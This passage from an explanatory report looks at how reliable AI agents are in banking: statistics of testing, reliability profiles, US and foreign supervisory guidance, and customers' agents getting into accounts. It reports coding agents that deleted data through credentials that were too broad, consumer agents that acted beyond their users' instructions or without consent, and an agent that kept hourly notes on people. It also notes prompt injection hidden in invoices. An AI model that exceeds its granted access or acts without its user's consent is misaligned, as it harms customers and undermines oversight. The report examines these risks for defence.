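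This approach can fail when engineers or regulators misjudge a design. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor. Investigators could still identify what the software had done and why, and Boeing could redesign it to compare two sensors.

Developers have very little evidence of this kind for a language model, so they have to rely much more on tests, which are least informative about rare failures. A bank can partly compensate with the conventional software around the model. Engineers can use their ordinary methods to trace and test the program that compares each house number with the customer's message, and that program's reliability does not depend on the model's.

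Most bank errors do not need to be as rare as aviation's standard requires. For address changes, one error in 10,000 may be acceptable if the bank finds the errors quickly and compensates the people affected. The case for a much stricter standard applies to actions that cannot be reversed and could harm many people at once.

### What an unexplained error adds

Suppose the bank's agent reverses the digits of a house number once in 30,000 tests. The developer adjusts the agent's instructions and runs the same message again, and the address is right. This is almost no evidence that the adjustment worked, because the agent might have got the address right on a second attempt anyway.

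When engineers know the cause, they can write a test that triggers the fault every time. They could check a repair to the Dalmellington fault by pressing Enter twice and seeing whether Horizon recorded the cash twice. If they don't know the cause, they have to show that the overall failure rate has fallen. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from one error in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the bank would need nearly 50,000 tests of each version. Alternatively, it can add a separate check that blocks this type of error, and test that check.

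A model update creates a similar problem. The 30,000 clean tests were of the old version, and if nobody knows what made it reliable, the bank cannot tell whether the new version is as reliable. Suppose the bank gathers its evidence from live work and handles 100,000 address changes a year. It will take almost four months to reach 30,000. If its supplier changes the model every three months, the bank will never gather enough evidence for any version.

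The bank can save some effort by running the old requests through the new version and comparing the tool calls. If only 50 of the 30,000 differ, a clerk can review those in an afternoon. This works well for addresses, but two summaries of the same chart will nearly always differ in wording, so a person would have to judge which differences matter. The comparison also cannot detect new errors on kinds of request the bank never saved.

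Common-mode failure may be more serious, because one fault can affect every institution that uses the model. An average failure rate does not reveal this risk. An agent that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong over a year could spread its errors evenly, or it could work perfectly except for 53 minutes in which it got every payment wrong. In the second case, a bank with a million payments a day would make about 36,500 bad payments in under an hour. If ten banks of that size used the same model, the total would be about 365,000, and all ten banks' helplines would be busy at the same time.

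Thirty thousand tests in an ordinary week would probably miss such a fault. It might depend on a date, an unusual message format or a change at the supplier, so every test that week would succeed or fail together, which violates the assumption that the tests are independent. Pooling the results of ten banks would not help much, because 300,000 error-free tests provide no more evidence about the fault than 30,000 if the condition that triggers it has not yet occurred.

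Shared platforms create the same risk within a single bank. According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform, Eliza. If a platform's credential template gives agents too much access, every agent built from that template can have the same fault.

Explaining the fault would help most at this point, because the other banks could then check for it before it affected them. Until someone explains it, they can limit the damage by capping the number and value of payments an agent may make in an hour, halting the agent automatically when the pattern of payments looks abnormal, and keeping enough trained staff to take over. A different supplier's model may also help as a backup, although models trained on similar data could share some weaknesses.

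### Reliability profiles for financial agents

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for putting such evidence together. An Agent Reliability Profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and operating environment. The claim is that the agent functions reliably within a stated boundary. They write the boundary of a deployment *D* as

S(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

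*T* is how much the agent does on its own, *O* is the setting in which it may work, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. Each part of the claim has to be open to disproof. For the bank's address agent, the boundary might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry for the address agent | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
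| Autonomy (*T*) | A clerk approves every change | Clerks approve proposals without reading them |
| Setting (*O*) | Requests in English from logged-in personal customers | The agent carries on with a request from a business customer |
| Actions (*A*⁺, *A*⁻) | May update addresses, may not close accounts or move money | Its credential allows it to close accounts |
| Controls (*C*) | Software compares each new address with the customer's message | The bank has documented the check but not switched it on |

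The rest of the profile states the evidence for the claim, minimum standards of performance, how long the claim holds, and who issued it. An agent that fails a minimum standard for safety cannot get a profile, however good its average performance. This prevents many small successes from outweighing one disaster, as they can in an overall score.

The scale of autonomy has five levels, from T0 to T4. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests. At T1 a person requests each action separately. At T2 the agent carries out several steps, but a person approves every important one. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. At T4 it acts without real-time approval.

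The τ-bench results are a reason to be wary of T3. If an agent is no more confident about its successes than its failures, it will not reliably ask for help with the tasks it is about to get wrong. T4 gives the agent more freedom, but software blocks every action outside the agent's limits, and the system must have a safe state to fall back on. For a narrow job with good automatic checks, T4 could therefore be safer than T3, even though no person approves the agent's actions.

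Hsu and colleagues call an agent's profile Asserted if it is based on the bank's own documents, Validated once the bank has tested the agent in the setting where it works, and Verified once a qualified outsider has run the same tests. A separate benchmark would allow comparisons between institutions under standard conditions. Model updates, new tools, wider credentials or weaker controls can void a profile or narrow what it covers, and the bank then has to repeat some or all of the tests.

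For platforms like Eliza, Hsu and colleagues propose a baseline profile that sets an upper limit on what any agent built on them can do. If even one agent exceeds that limit, the claim is false and every profile that depends on it becomes void. The designers would have to enforce the limit in software, because no bank could check the settings of thousands of changing agents by hand.

A baseline profile covers only containment, so an agent could stay within its limits and still do its work badly. An ordinary profile also covers performance, but it is evidence about one configuration at one time. Hsu and colleagues exclude fairness, explainability, data governance, legal compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity from its scope, although some of the evidence may help to judge them.

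A profile also cannot remove the limit set by the rule of three. If a bank has tested its payment agent 3,000 times without an error, an independent assessor can confirm the result, but it still rules out only failure rates above about one in 1,000. The most useful entry for common-mode failure may be the model's name and version. A supervisor with profiles from every bank could count how many rely on the same model and would know which banks to warn if it failed, but could not tell from the profiles how likely such a failure was.

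## What bank supervisors require of AI agents

US bank supervisors do not require a reliability profile for AI agents or set a maximum failure rate. Their detailed guidance on the models banks rely on dated from 2011, but in April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that excludes AI agents. In November one supervisor told its examiners what to consider when a bank uses agents, but placed no new requirements on banks.

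Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide most state-chartered banks between them. Their examiners inspect a bank's records, question its staff and press it to correct the problems they find.

### The 2011 guidance and a payment agent

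The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance in April 2011 on model risk management, which is how banks test, challenge, monitor and limit the models they rely on. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, with small changes, as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The agencies defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. An AI agent fits this definition awkwardly because it produces a payment or a letter instead of an estimate, but the agencies added in a footnote that approaches outside the definition should also go through a rigorous control process.

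Suppose the bank in the earlier examples also has a payment agent. Business customers forward their suppliers' invoices, and the agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's account and releases a payment of up to $10,000. The agent runs on a large language model that the bank rents from a developer.

The 2011 guidance would first have the bank evaluate the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. Developers should document the theory, data, choice of variables and mathematics. For a default model, a bank can explain why the model counts missed payments and compare the weight they receive with published research. The bank can do little of this for the payment agent, because it did not choose the language model's training data and usually cannot see it, and nobody can identify the parameters that turn an invoice for $1,450 into a payment of $1,450. The bank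 can justify only the parts it built, such as the list of tools and the program that compares each payment with its invoice.

The agencies also recommended changing a model's inputs slightly, because a large change in the output suggests that the model is unstable. The bank can test its agent this way by moving the total to another corner of the invoice or writing the date in a different format. If the agent still pays correctly, that is useful evidence that it can handle the variations the bank thought to test, but it does not show why the design should work on other invoices.

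Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, suits the agent much better. A bank can check a payment against the invoice on the same day, but it may wait years to learn whether a mortgage will default.

When a model's results fall outside the expected range, the guidance says the bank should investigate whether the model leaves something out, contains a mistake, or whether the difference is just random variation consistent with acceptable performance. The agencies wrote that the purpose is "to test the model, not individual forecast values", so even the 2011 guidance did not ask banks to explain every miss.

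That tolerance makes sense for estimates. If a model gives a borrower a 2 per cent chance of default and she defaults, the estimate may still be right, because about two in a hundred such borrowers would be expected to default. But if the agent pays Hartley Joinery's invoice to Hartley Jewellers, it has made an error, however accurate it is on average. The bank has to correct each wrong payment as well as judge the model.

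Ongoing monitoring checks that a model still works once it is in use. The bank can track the agent's payments daily and count how often clerks override its proposals. The agencies treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model needs revision. They also wanted banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. A bank that rents its language model cannot ensure this, because the developer runs the model. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, which is not often enough for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

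The Federal Reserve described effective challenge as a guiding principle of its guidance, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. These people need incentives, competence and influence. The bank can set up a team separate from the one that built the agent, reward that team for finding faults and let it block the agent's release. Competence is harder to provide because the team cannot study a design that the developer keeps secret and only partly understands. The team's influence is also limited, since it can make the bank restrict what the agent's credential allows or switch the agent off, but can rarely make the developer retrain the model.

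A strict examiner might therefore have rejected the payment agent on conceptual soundness alone. However, the guidance let a bank use a model it could not fully validate beforehand, because of scarce data "or other limitations", if the bank documented the gap, told managers and users about it, and reduced the uncertainty with compensating controls. For the payment agent, these could include the $10,000 limit, the comparison with the invoice and a clerk's approval of any new recipient. It was less clear whether this provision could cover a model that nobody expected ever to validate fully, rather than one that lacked data only in its first year.

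### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC issued the new guidance with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that scores loan applications. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies expect banks to determine the controls through their own risk management. The payment agent, which could only partly satisfy the earlier guidance, therefore now has no guidance written for it.

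The agencies also made the guidance weaker for the models it does cover. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old text generally applied from $1 billion. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. According to another footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

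The revision relaxes the requirement that is hardest for language models to meet. The agencies now accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be impractical for some models, and that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may work better. Developers of language models might have welcomed this change in 2025, but the 2026 document that introduced it does not apply to language models.

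The agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", covering generative and agentic AI in particular. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public, often as a first step towards new guidance. In May, the law firm Goodwin's note *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned. It also reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted to know whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". By late November there was no clear sign that the agencies had issued the request. The FDIC published a different request that month, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. It mentions agentic AI but is about how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

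### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54 and a guide for its examiners. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence", which the US government adopted that autumn in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not mean the systems are more capable than people. The OCC wrote the framework with help from AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

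The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the payment agent sends money to the wrong company, that is an operational risk, as it would be if a clerk had done it.

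The OCC sorts sixteen components, or areas of control, under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may it make, and from which accounts? |
| Risk | Risk classification | What happens if it pays the wrong company? |
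| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What would stop a payment above the limit? |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who is accountable for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff switch it off and still pay invoices? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

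Several details of the OCC's framework address failures like those at the Medicare portal and PocketOS. The OCC suggests that banks state an agent's purpose in terms they can test. If the agent acts outside that purpose, examiners may treat it as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). If the coding agent at PocketOS had deleted a volume that nobody needed, the deletion would have done no harm, but it would still have shown that the agent's credential was too broad. A bank that counts such cases as failures can narrow the credential before an agent deletes something important.

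The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect, which is what human approval has meant so far. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the volume of work among the factors that may determine which kind a bank uses. If a clerk needed 30 seconds to check each payment, a bank with a million payments a day would need more than 1,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts. Such a bank would presumably require approval only for large or unusual payments and monitor the rest.

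A person who monitors an agent's payments may be able to stop it only after it has sent several wrong ones, so for wire transfers, monitoring is a much weaker safeguard than approval. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, because banks may have to prove that their oversight was more than "a nominal click".

The OCC has also adapted some of the old ideas about models. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the OCC recognizes that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier can change it. Monitoring may have to cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. The OCC does not say how rare those events must be to be acceptable, or how many error-free tests would justify letting an agent move money.

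### Why a simple agent can be riskier than a sophisticated one

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. Examiners may judge a use by its consequences, how much freedom the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

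The simple agent, though easier to understand, can lose more money than the drafting model. Suppose the agent pays any invoice under $5,000 from a supplier on an approved list. A programmer can read its rules in a few minutes, but if a thief gets a false supplier onto the list, the agent will pay every invoice the thief sends, and the money may be gone before anyone notices. The drafting model might invent a sentence in an internal memo for reasons nobody can explain, but an employee reads the memo before anyone acts on it.

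The April guidance classifies systems by how they work, and it would not apply to either the payment agent or the drafting tool. It excludes the drafting tool because it is generative, and most rule-based software because it involves no statistical or economic theory. The November framework classifies systems by what they can do, which is a better guide to the damage they could cause.

Sophistication still affects risk more than the example suggests. The simple agent's possible failures are mostly visible in its rules, so the bank can write a test for each one. A language model that reads invoices can fail in ways nobody has listed. It may also follow an instruction hidden in an invoice (prompt injection), whereas the rules-based agent reads only the fields its programmer chose. If both agents have the same credential, the language model agent should get more testing and probably a lower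 payment limit.

### The four tiers, applied to two uses

The framework includes four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring summarise them as follows:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with little or no reversibility and a high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, with a person monitoring | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
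| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with reversible effects | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, general help with code |

An agent that changes customers' addresses is not among the examples. If a clerk approves every change, the agent has most of the features of Tier 3. But it handles personal data, and a change is only partly reversible once the bank has posted a card, so a cautious bank might put it in Tier 2. Without the clerk, the agent acts directly, and Tier 2 would fit if somebody monitors the changes and can hold back the cards. If the agent works alone and the cards go out the same evening, Tier 1 fits better.

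A coding agent is harder to classify because its tier depends on what it can access. General help with code is in Tier 4, but help with "internal code or data access changes" is in Tier 2. Suppose a bank gives a coding agent a task in a test environment and, like PocketOS, leaves a token that gives control of the production database where the agent can find it. The bank's inventory would probably list the agent as a Tier 4 tool, but its ability to destroy customer records would put it in Tier 1. Crowell & Moring advise banks to classify a tool by its permissions and potential effects instead of its label.

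The tiers leave banks a lot of discretion. The framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Two banks could therefore classify identical address agents differently. This is tolerable if both have good reasons, but a bank could also pick the lower tier to avoid expensive controls.

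The tiers also apply to one use at a time. A bank could have fifty agents in Tier 3, all built on the same model, and a fault in that model could affect all of them in the same hour. The OCC mentions dependencies between systems as a factor in classifying a use, but says it does not mean to imply any requirement to add up AI risk across a bank. The 2011 and April 2026 guidance both advised banks to assess their model risk in aggregate, including common factors that could affect several models at once. This advice on common-mode failure would have been especially useful for agents.

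### How much explanation the OCC looks for

Explainability is one factor in the tiers, alongside consequences, reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) treats an output as explainable if someone can trace it to a rationale that satisfies the bank's legal obligations. Its example is the notice of reasons that a US lender must send when it refuses credit.

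By this standard, the explanation a bank needs depends on the law that covers the decision. A lender has to tell a rejected applicant the actual reason for the refusal, such as that her income was too low for the loan, but it does not have to describe the activity of a neural network. If a language model made the decision, the bank may have no reliable way of knowing whether income was the real reason, because the model's written rationale can omit what influenced it. With a readable scoring rule, the bank can check which factors led to the refusal.

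No comparable notice applies when an agent pays the wrong company. The customer needs the money back and a record of what the agent did. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the things banks should consider include records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system and reversing its harmful actions.

An unexplained error is a bigger problem when the bank has to find everyone it harmed. The OCC suggests that after a "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. Fujitsu could search for other victims of the Dalmellington defect because it knew the pattern. If the payment agent misreads one invoice for no apparent reason, the bank has no pattern to search for and would have to compare every payment with its invoice. Software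 could do that overnight if the bank had kept the invoices. If the agent had told customers the wrong fee over the phone, the bank would need recordings of the calls and a lot of staff time.

### What an examiner can do about a weak control

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that regulators were stepping up their scrutiny of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Two of them said the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on their systems, how they approve and monitor actions, and whether they can audit an agent's decisions. The agencies also asked how a bank would shut an agent down. The agencies declined to comment, so the account depends on unnamed sources, but the questions closely resemble the framework the OCC published three weeks later.

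Examiners can question a bank more easily than they can make it change. To require a change, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Under standards that the OCC and the FDIC put into effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared, an examiner needs either an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that creates a material financial risk. A possible future violation or a departure from the framework is not enough. Crowell & Moring note that the financial-risk criteria can still justify a finding before any loss occurs.

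The new standards protect a bank from losses better than they protect its customers from small, scattered errors. The payment agent has never exceeded the $10,000 limit in the bank's policy, but its credential lets it send any amount. An examiner could plausibly argue that this is a material financial risk, because errors in a single afternoon might cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars. The address agent sends about 100 bank cards a year to the wrong house. The cost is trivial for a large bank, so unless the errors violate a law, the examiner may only be able to recommend a fix.

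Consumer law closes some of this gap. The OCC stresses that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and specifically mentions hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies. If an agent tells a customer that an overdraft is free when it costs $35, the bank may have misled her whether or not anyone can explain the mistake, because the law applies to what she was told.

Guidance on suppliers is also becoming looser. The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Like the current guidance, the new version would set no enforceable standards. It would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. Banks that depend on a handful of AI developers could easily use these grounds to accept risk from their language models.

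### Supervisors outside the United States

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, completed a list of twelve practices for AI in October 2026. It cannot bind its members, but national supervisors often build on its work. The practices cover triggers for human approval and compensating controls for models that are hard to explain. These controls are similar to the provision in the 2011 US guidance, and they give banks a way to use the payment agent that does not depend on progress in interpretability.

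Given the τ-bench results, a good trigger for the payment agent would be a fact that ordinary software can check, such as a new recipient or a payment over $5,000, rather than the agent's reported uncertainty.

The Board dropped the idea of an AI agent as a "synthetic employee". The comparison is somewhat useful because an agent, like an employee, needs its own identity in the records and permissions suited to its job. But it could mislead a bank about who is responsible. An agent cannot lose its job or appear before a tribunal, and a bank that thinks of it as staff may be tempted to blame it, much as the Post Office blamed its sub-postmasters.

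The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, issued guidance on 24 November 2026 about senior managers' responsibility for AI. Under existing rules, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against her personally, but it must show that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

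This duty works reasonably well for unexplained errors because it concerns what the manager did. Nobody can explain why the model misread an invoice, but she can show that she limited the agent's credential, had it tested on real invoices, read the reports and stopped it when errors rose. If she let it pay invoices without taking any of these steps, the fact that nobody can explain these models would be a poor defence. It might even count against her, because she let the agent move money knowing that nobody could predict its errors. The regime is less useful when the fault lies with a developer that the FCA does not supervise. Blaming the manager for a bug on the developer's servers would be unfair unless she had ignored ways to limit the damage.

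The European Union has postponed its binding rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk AI includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that only pays invoices. The OCC, however, puts autonomous payment agents in its top tier.

### The dispute over binding rules

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that US examiners already have tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance has stopped short of rules. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* discusses the April footnote and argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, but that a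 bank's general duty to manage its risks still applies, as do the laws on what it does with an AI system's output.

Some evidence supports this view. The agencies found that many banks had read the 2023 guidance on suppliers as a set of requirements and applied the strictest oversight to every supplier. Such a bank may examine its cleaning contractor as carefully as the developer of its payment agent. Detailed rules for AI could similarly lead banks to spend their effort on paperwork for drafting tools.

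American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, did not fit language models and that applying it rigidly had slowed their use, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The article also doubts that banks are as free as they appear, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labelled guidance. That finding concerned Congress's right to review the guidance and did not make every recommendation binding, but it suggests that banks can feel obliged to follow a document that formally requires nothing. The OCC's framework has since partly addressed the lack of a replacement, but it covers only the banks that the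 OCC supervises and describes only what a bank "may" or "could" do.

Some state attorneys general and US senators want binding rules. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has also pressed for a narrower change that would restore the power examiners recently lost. In October 2026 she asked the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her main concern was cyberattacks that use AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat on the same committee, told a November hearing that agents looking for risk could set off a run on banks, FedScoop reports. That danger comes largely from customers' own agents, which some banks have begun to block.

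State regulators are issuing their own guidance on AI without waiting for Congress. Crowell & Moring report that the association of state bank supervisors released an AI framework in September 2026, and that New York's financial regulator issued an advisory in May that mentions extra testing and human review of AI-written code. A bank that operates nationally may face several overlapping sets of advice, so even the industry has a reason to want a single federal rule.

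Much of the disagreement is about timing. Existing duties are strongest after a customer has lost money or the bank has broken a law. Acting after an error may be enough if it is a wrong address that the bank notices the same day, but not if an agent sends a thousand irreversible payments in one morning. An examiner who sees a dangerous credential beforehand needs the power to have it changed, but under the November standards she may first have to argue about whether the risk is material.

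Opponents of binding rules are right that some rules would be bad. A duty to explain every output of a language model would amount to a ban, because no bank could comply. A fixed number of tests would be too many for a drafting tool and too few for a payment system. But other duties would not go out of date when the models change. Rules could require a bank to limit each agent's credential to its job, keep a log that the agent cannot alter, be able to stop the agent at once, and find and compensate everyone affected by an error. The OCC already suggests most of these. Making them compulsory for Tier 1 uses would add little work for a bank that follows the suggestions, and it would let examiners act on a violation before money was lost.

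## Customers' AI agents inside bank accounts

A bank can test its own agents and restrict their credentials, but it has much less control over an agent that a customer installs on her phone and gives her banking password. Meta released one such agent, Muse, in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. Muse can fill in forms, book flights and make payments. It reached five million downloads much faster than the ChatGPT app had, according to Centrum.cz's *„Pošlu ti svůj svět, pokud mi pošleš tvůj“*. Within six weeks of Muse's release, several of the largest US banks and brokerages said they would not let outside agents move customers' money.

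### What Axios reported

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October 2026, reported that major US banks were detecting AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. In most cases customers had given an agent their username and password so it could act for them, although most banks require people to log in themselves. More worryingly, Axios also reported that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence for these claims varies.

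| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents try to log in with customers' passwords | The head of the brokerage Charles Schwab says publicly that his firm blocks them |
| Some agents acted beyond their instructions | Unnamed sources, with few details |
| An agent rang a bank to complain without asking the customer | The Axios reporter's account of her reporting |
| Morgan Stanley has seen no rogue agents on its platforms | A spokesperson's statement |
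| Customers lost money | No report establishes a loss |

Madison Mills, who wrote the report, was more cautious in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. She said the agents were not going rogue or emptying accounts, and were largely doing what their users had asked, though without the bank's permission. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Axios did not say how many accounts were affected.

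A bank also may not know when an agent has exceeded its instructions. The bank can see a transfer, but the customer typed her request into another company's app, so unless she complains, the bank can only guess what she asked for. One bank executive told Axios that their bank struggles to tell whether a customer has authorized an agent at all.

The number of AI agents trying to access customers' accounts may be small. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said his firm was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by the major agents each week. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, he says the number is "not many" because people are not using agents for their finances in that way. Schwab can count only the attempts it detects, so the true number could be higher.

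### Sharing a password

Suppose a customer wants an agent to review her spending. The simplest way to give it access is to share her username and password. The agent uses them to log in to the bank's website, and if the bank texts her a one-time code, she passes that on too. The agent can then do anything she could do on the website, including sending money.

The bank's systems treat the agent as the customer. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, the agent has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. The bank's log therefore records the agent's transfers under the customer's name. Giving the agent the code for the second security check also defeats that check, which is meant to make a stolen password useless by itself.

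A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. This source and the executive who spoke to Axios could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. A bank may detect software because it clicks faster than a person could, but the bank still would not know what the customer had told the software to do, or whether it belonged to her or to a thief.

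Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognize legitimate agents and record their actions separately from customers' own. It would not limit what an agent could do after logging in, and a thief's software could leave out the signal.

### Connecting through a permissioned interface

The other way for an agent to reach an account is through an interface that the bank provides for outside software. The customer tells her agent to connect, and the agent sends her to the bank's login page. She logs in herself, so the agent never receives her password, and she chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, like the one the PocketOS agent found, that carries only the permissions the bank attached to it.

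If the token only allows reading, the agent can request the customer's balances and transactions. If the model decides that its review should include a $4,000 payment and the agent asks the bank to make it, the bank's software checks the token, finds no permission to make payments and refuses. It refuses whether the model misread her message, followed an instruction hidden on a web page or failed for a reason nobody can find.

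Citi already offers limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers, companies that connect customers' apps to their banks. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, for a connection that would let outside AI tools check balances and do research but not move money. Schwab has to make the connection read-only through the permissions it grants because, as IBTimes UK explains, MCP does not do that.

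PocketOS's founder had also thought his token had narrow permissions, so Schwab should test its own tokens' permissions before relying on them. This is much easier than testing the agent. Schwab's engineers can use a read-only token to request every kind of transaction and confirm that the software refuses each one. They do not need 30,000 attempts, because software that applies a fixed rule should refuse the same request every time.

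The limit applies only to requests that come through the interface. If the customer has also given the agent her password, it can still log in as her. An agent that telephones the call centre, as in the case Mills described, avoids the interface. Read-only access also does not keep information private after the agent has read it. Centrum.cz reported that developers who obtained a copy of a Muse agent's files found that it wrote notes every hour about people in the user's life. If an agent keeps similar notes about money, the bank cannot delete them.

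A permissioned interface could also allow some payments. A bank could let an agent pay the customer's existing electricity supplier up to $200 a month, and ask her to approve any other payment in the bank's own app. If the agent then submitted a $4,000 payment to a stranger, the bank would not send it without her approval. The bank needs to send the approval request itself, because an agent that controlled the request could describe the payment wrongly or fail to ask.

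### What the banks and the agents' makers say

| Institution | Position on outside agents | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data through open-banking providers |
| Citi | May not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Planned connection for balances and research |
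| Bank of America | Restricts access | Wants a person to authorize money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but may restrict or block tools | Use at the customer's own risk |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes him warning that "there could be thousands" of rogue agents. Wurster objects that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* quotes him asking "who's liable?" if something goes wrong.

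Bank of America's position on agents is less restrictive. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorizes money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank is also writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. In Canada too, several of the biggest banks have banned agents such as Muse, Global News reports in *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow*.

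Meta says Muse asks for the user's consent at sensitive steps, according to Centrum.cz's *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům*. Meta also warns users that Muse can make mistakes or do unexpected things, and tells them to supervise it and check its permissions. The consent step is useful only if it covers every payment, and Annica Benning's shopping agent apparently did not ask before spending store credit. If Muse relies on the model to recognize sensitive steps, an unexplained error could both cause a payment and skip the request for consent.

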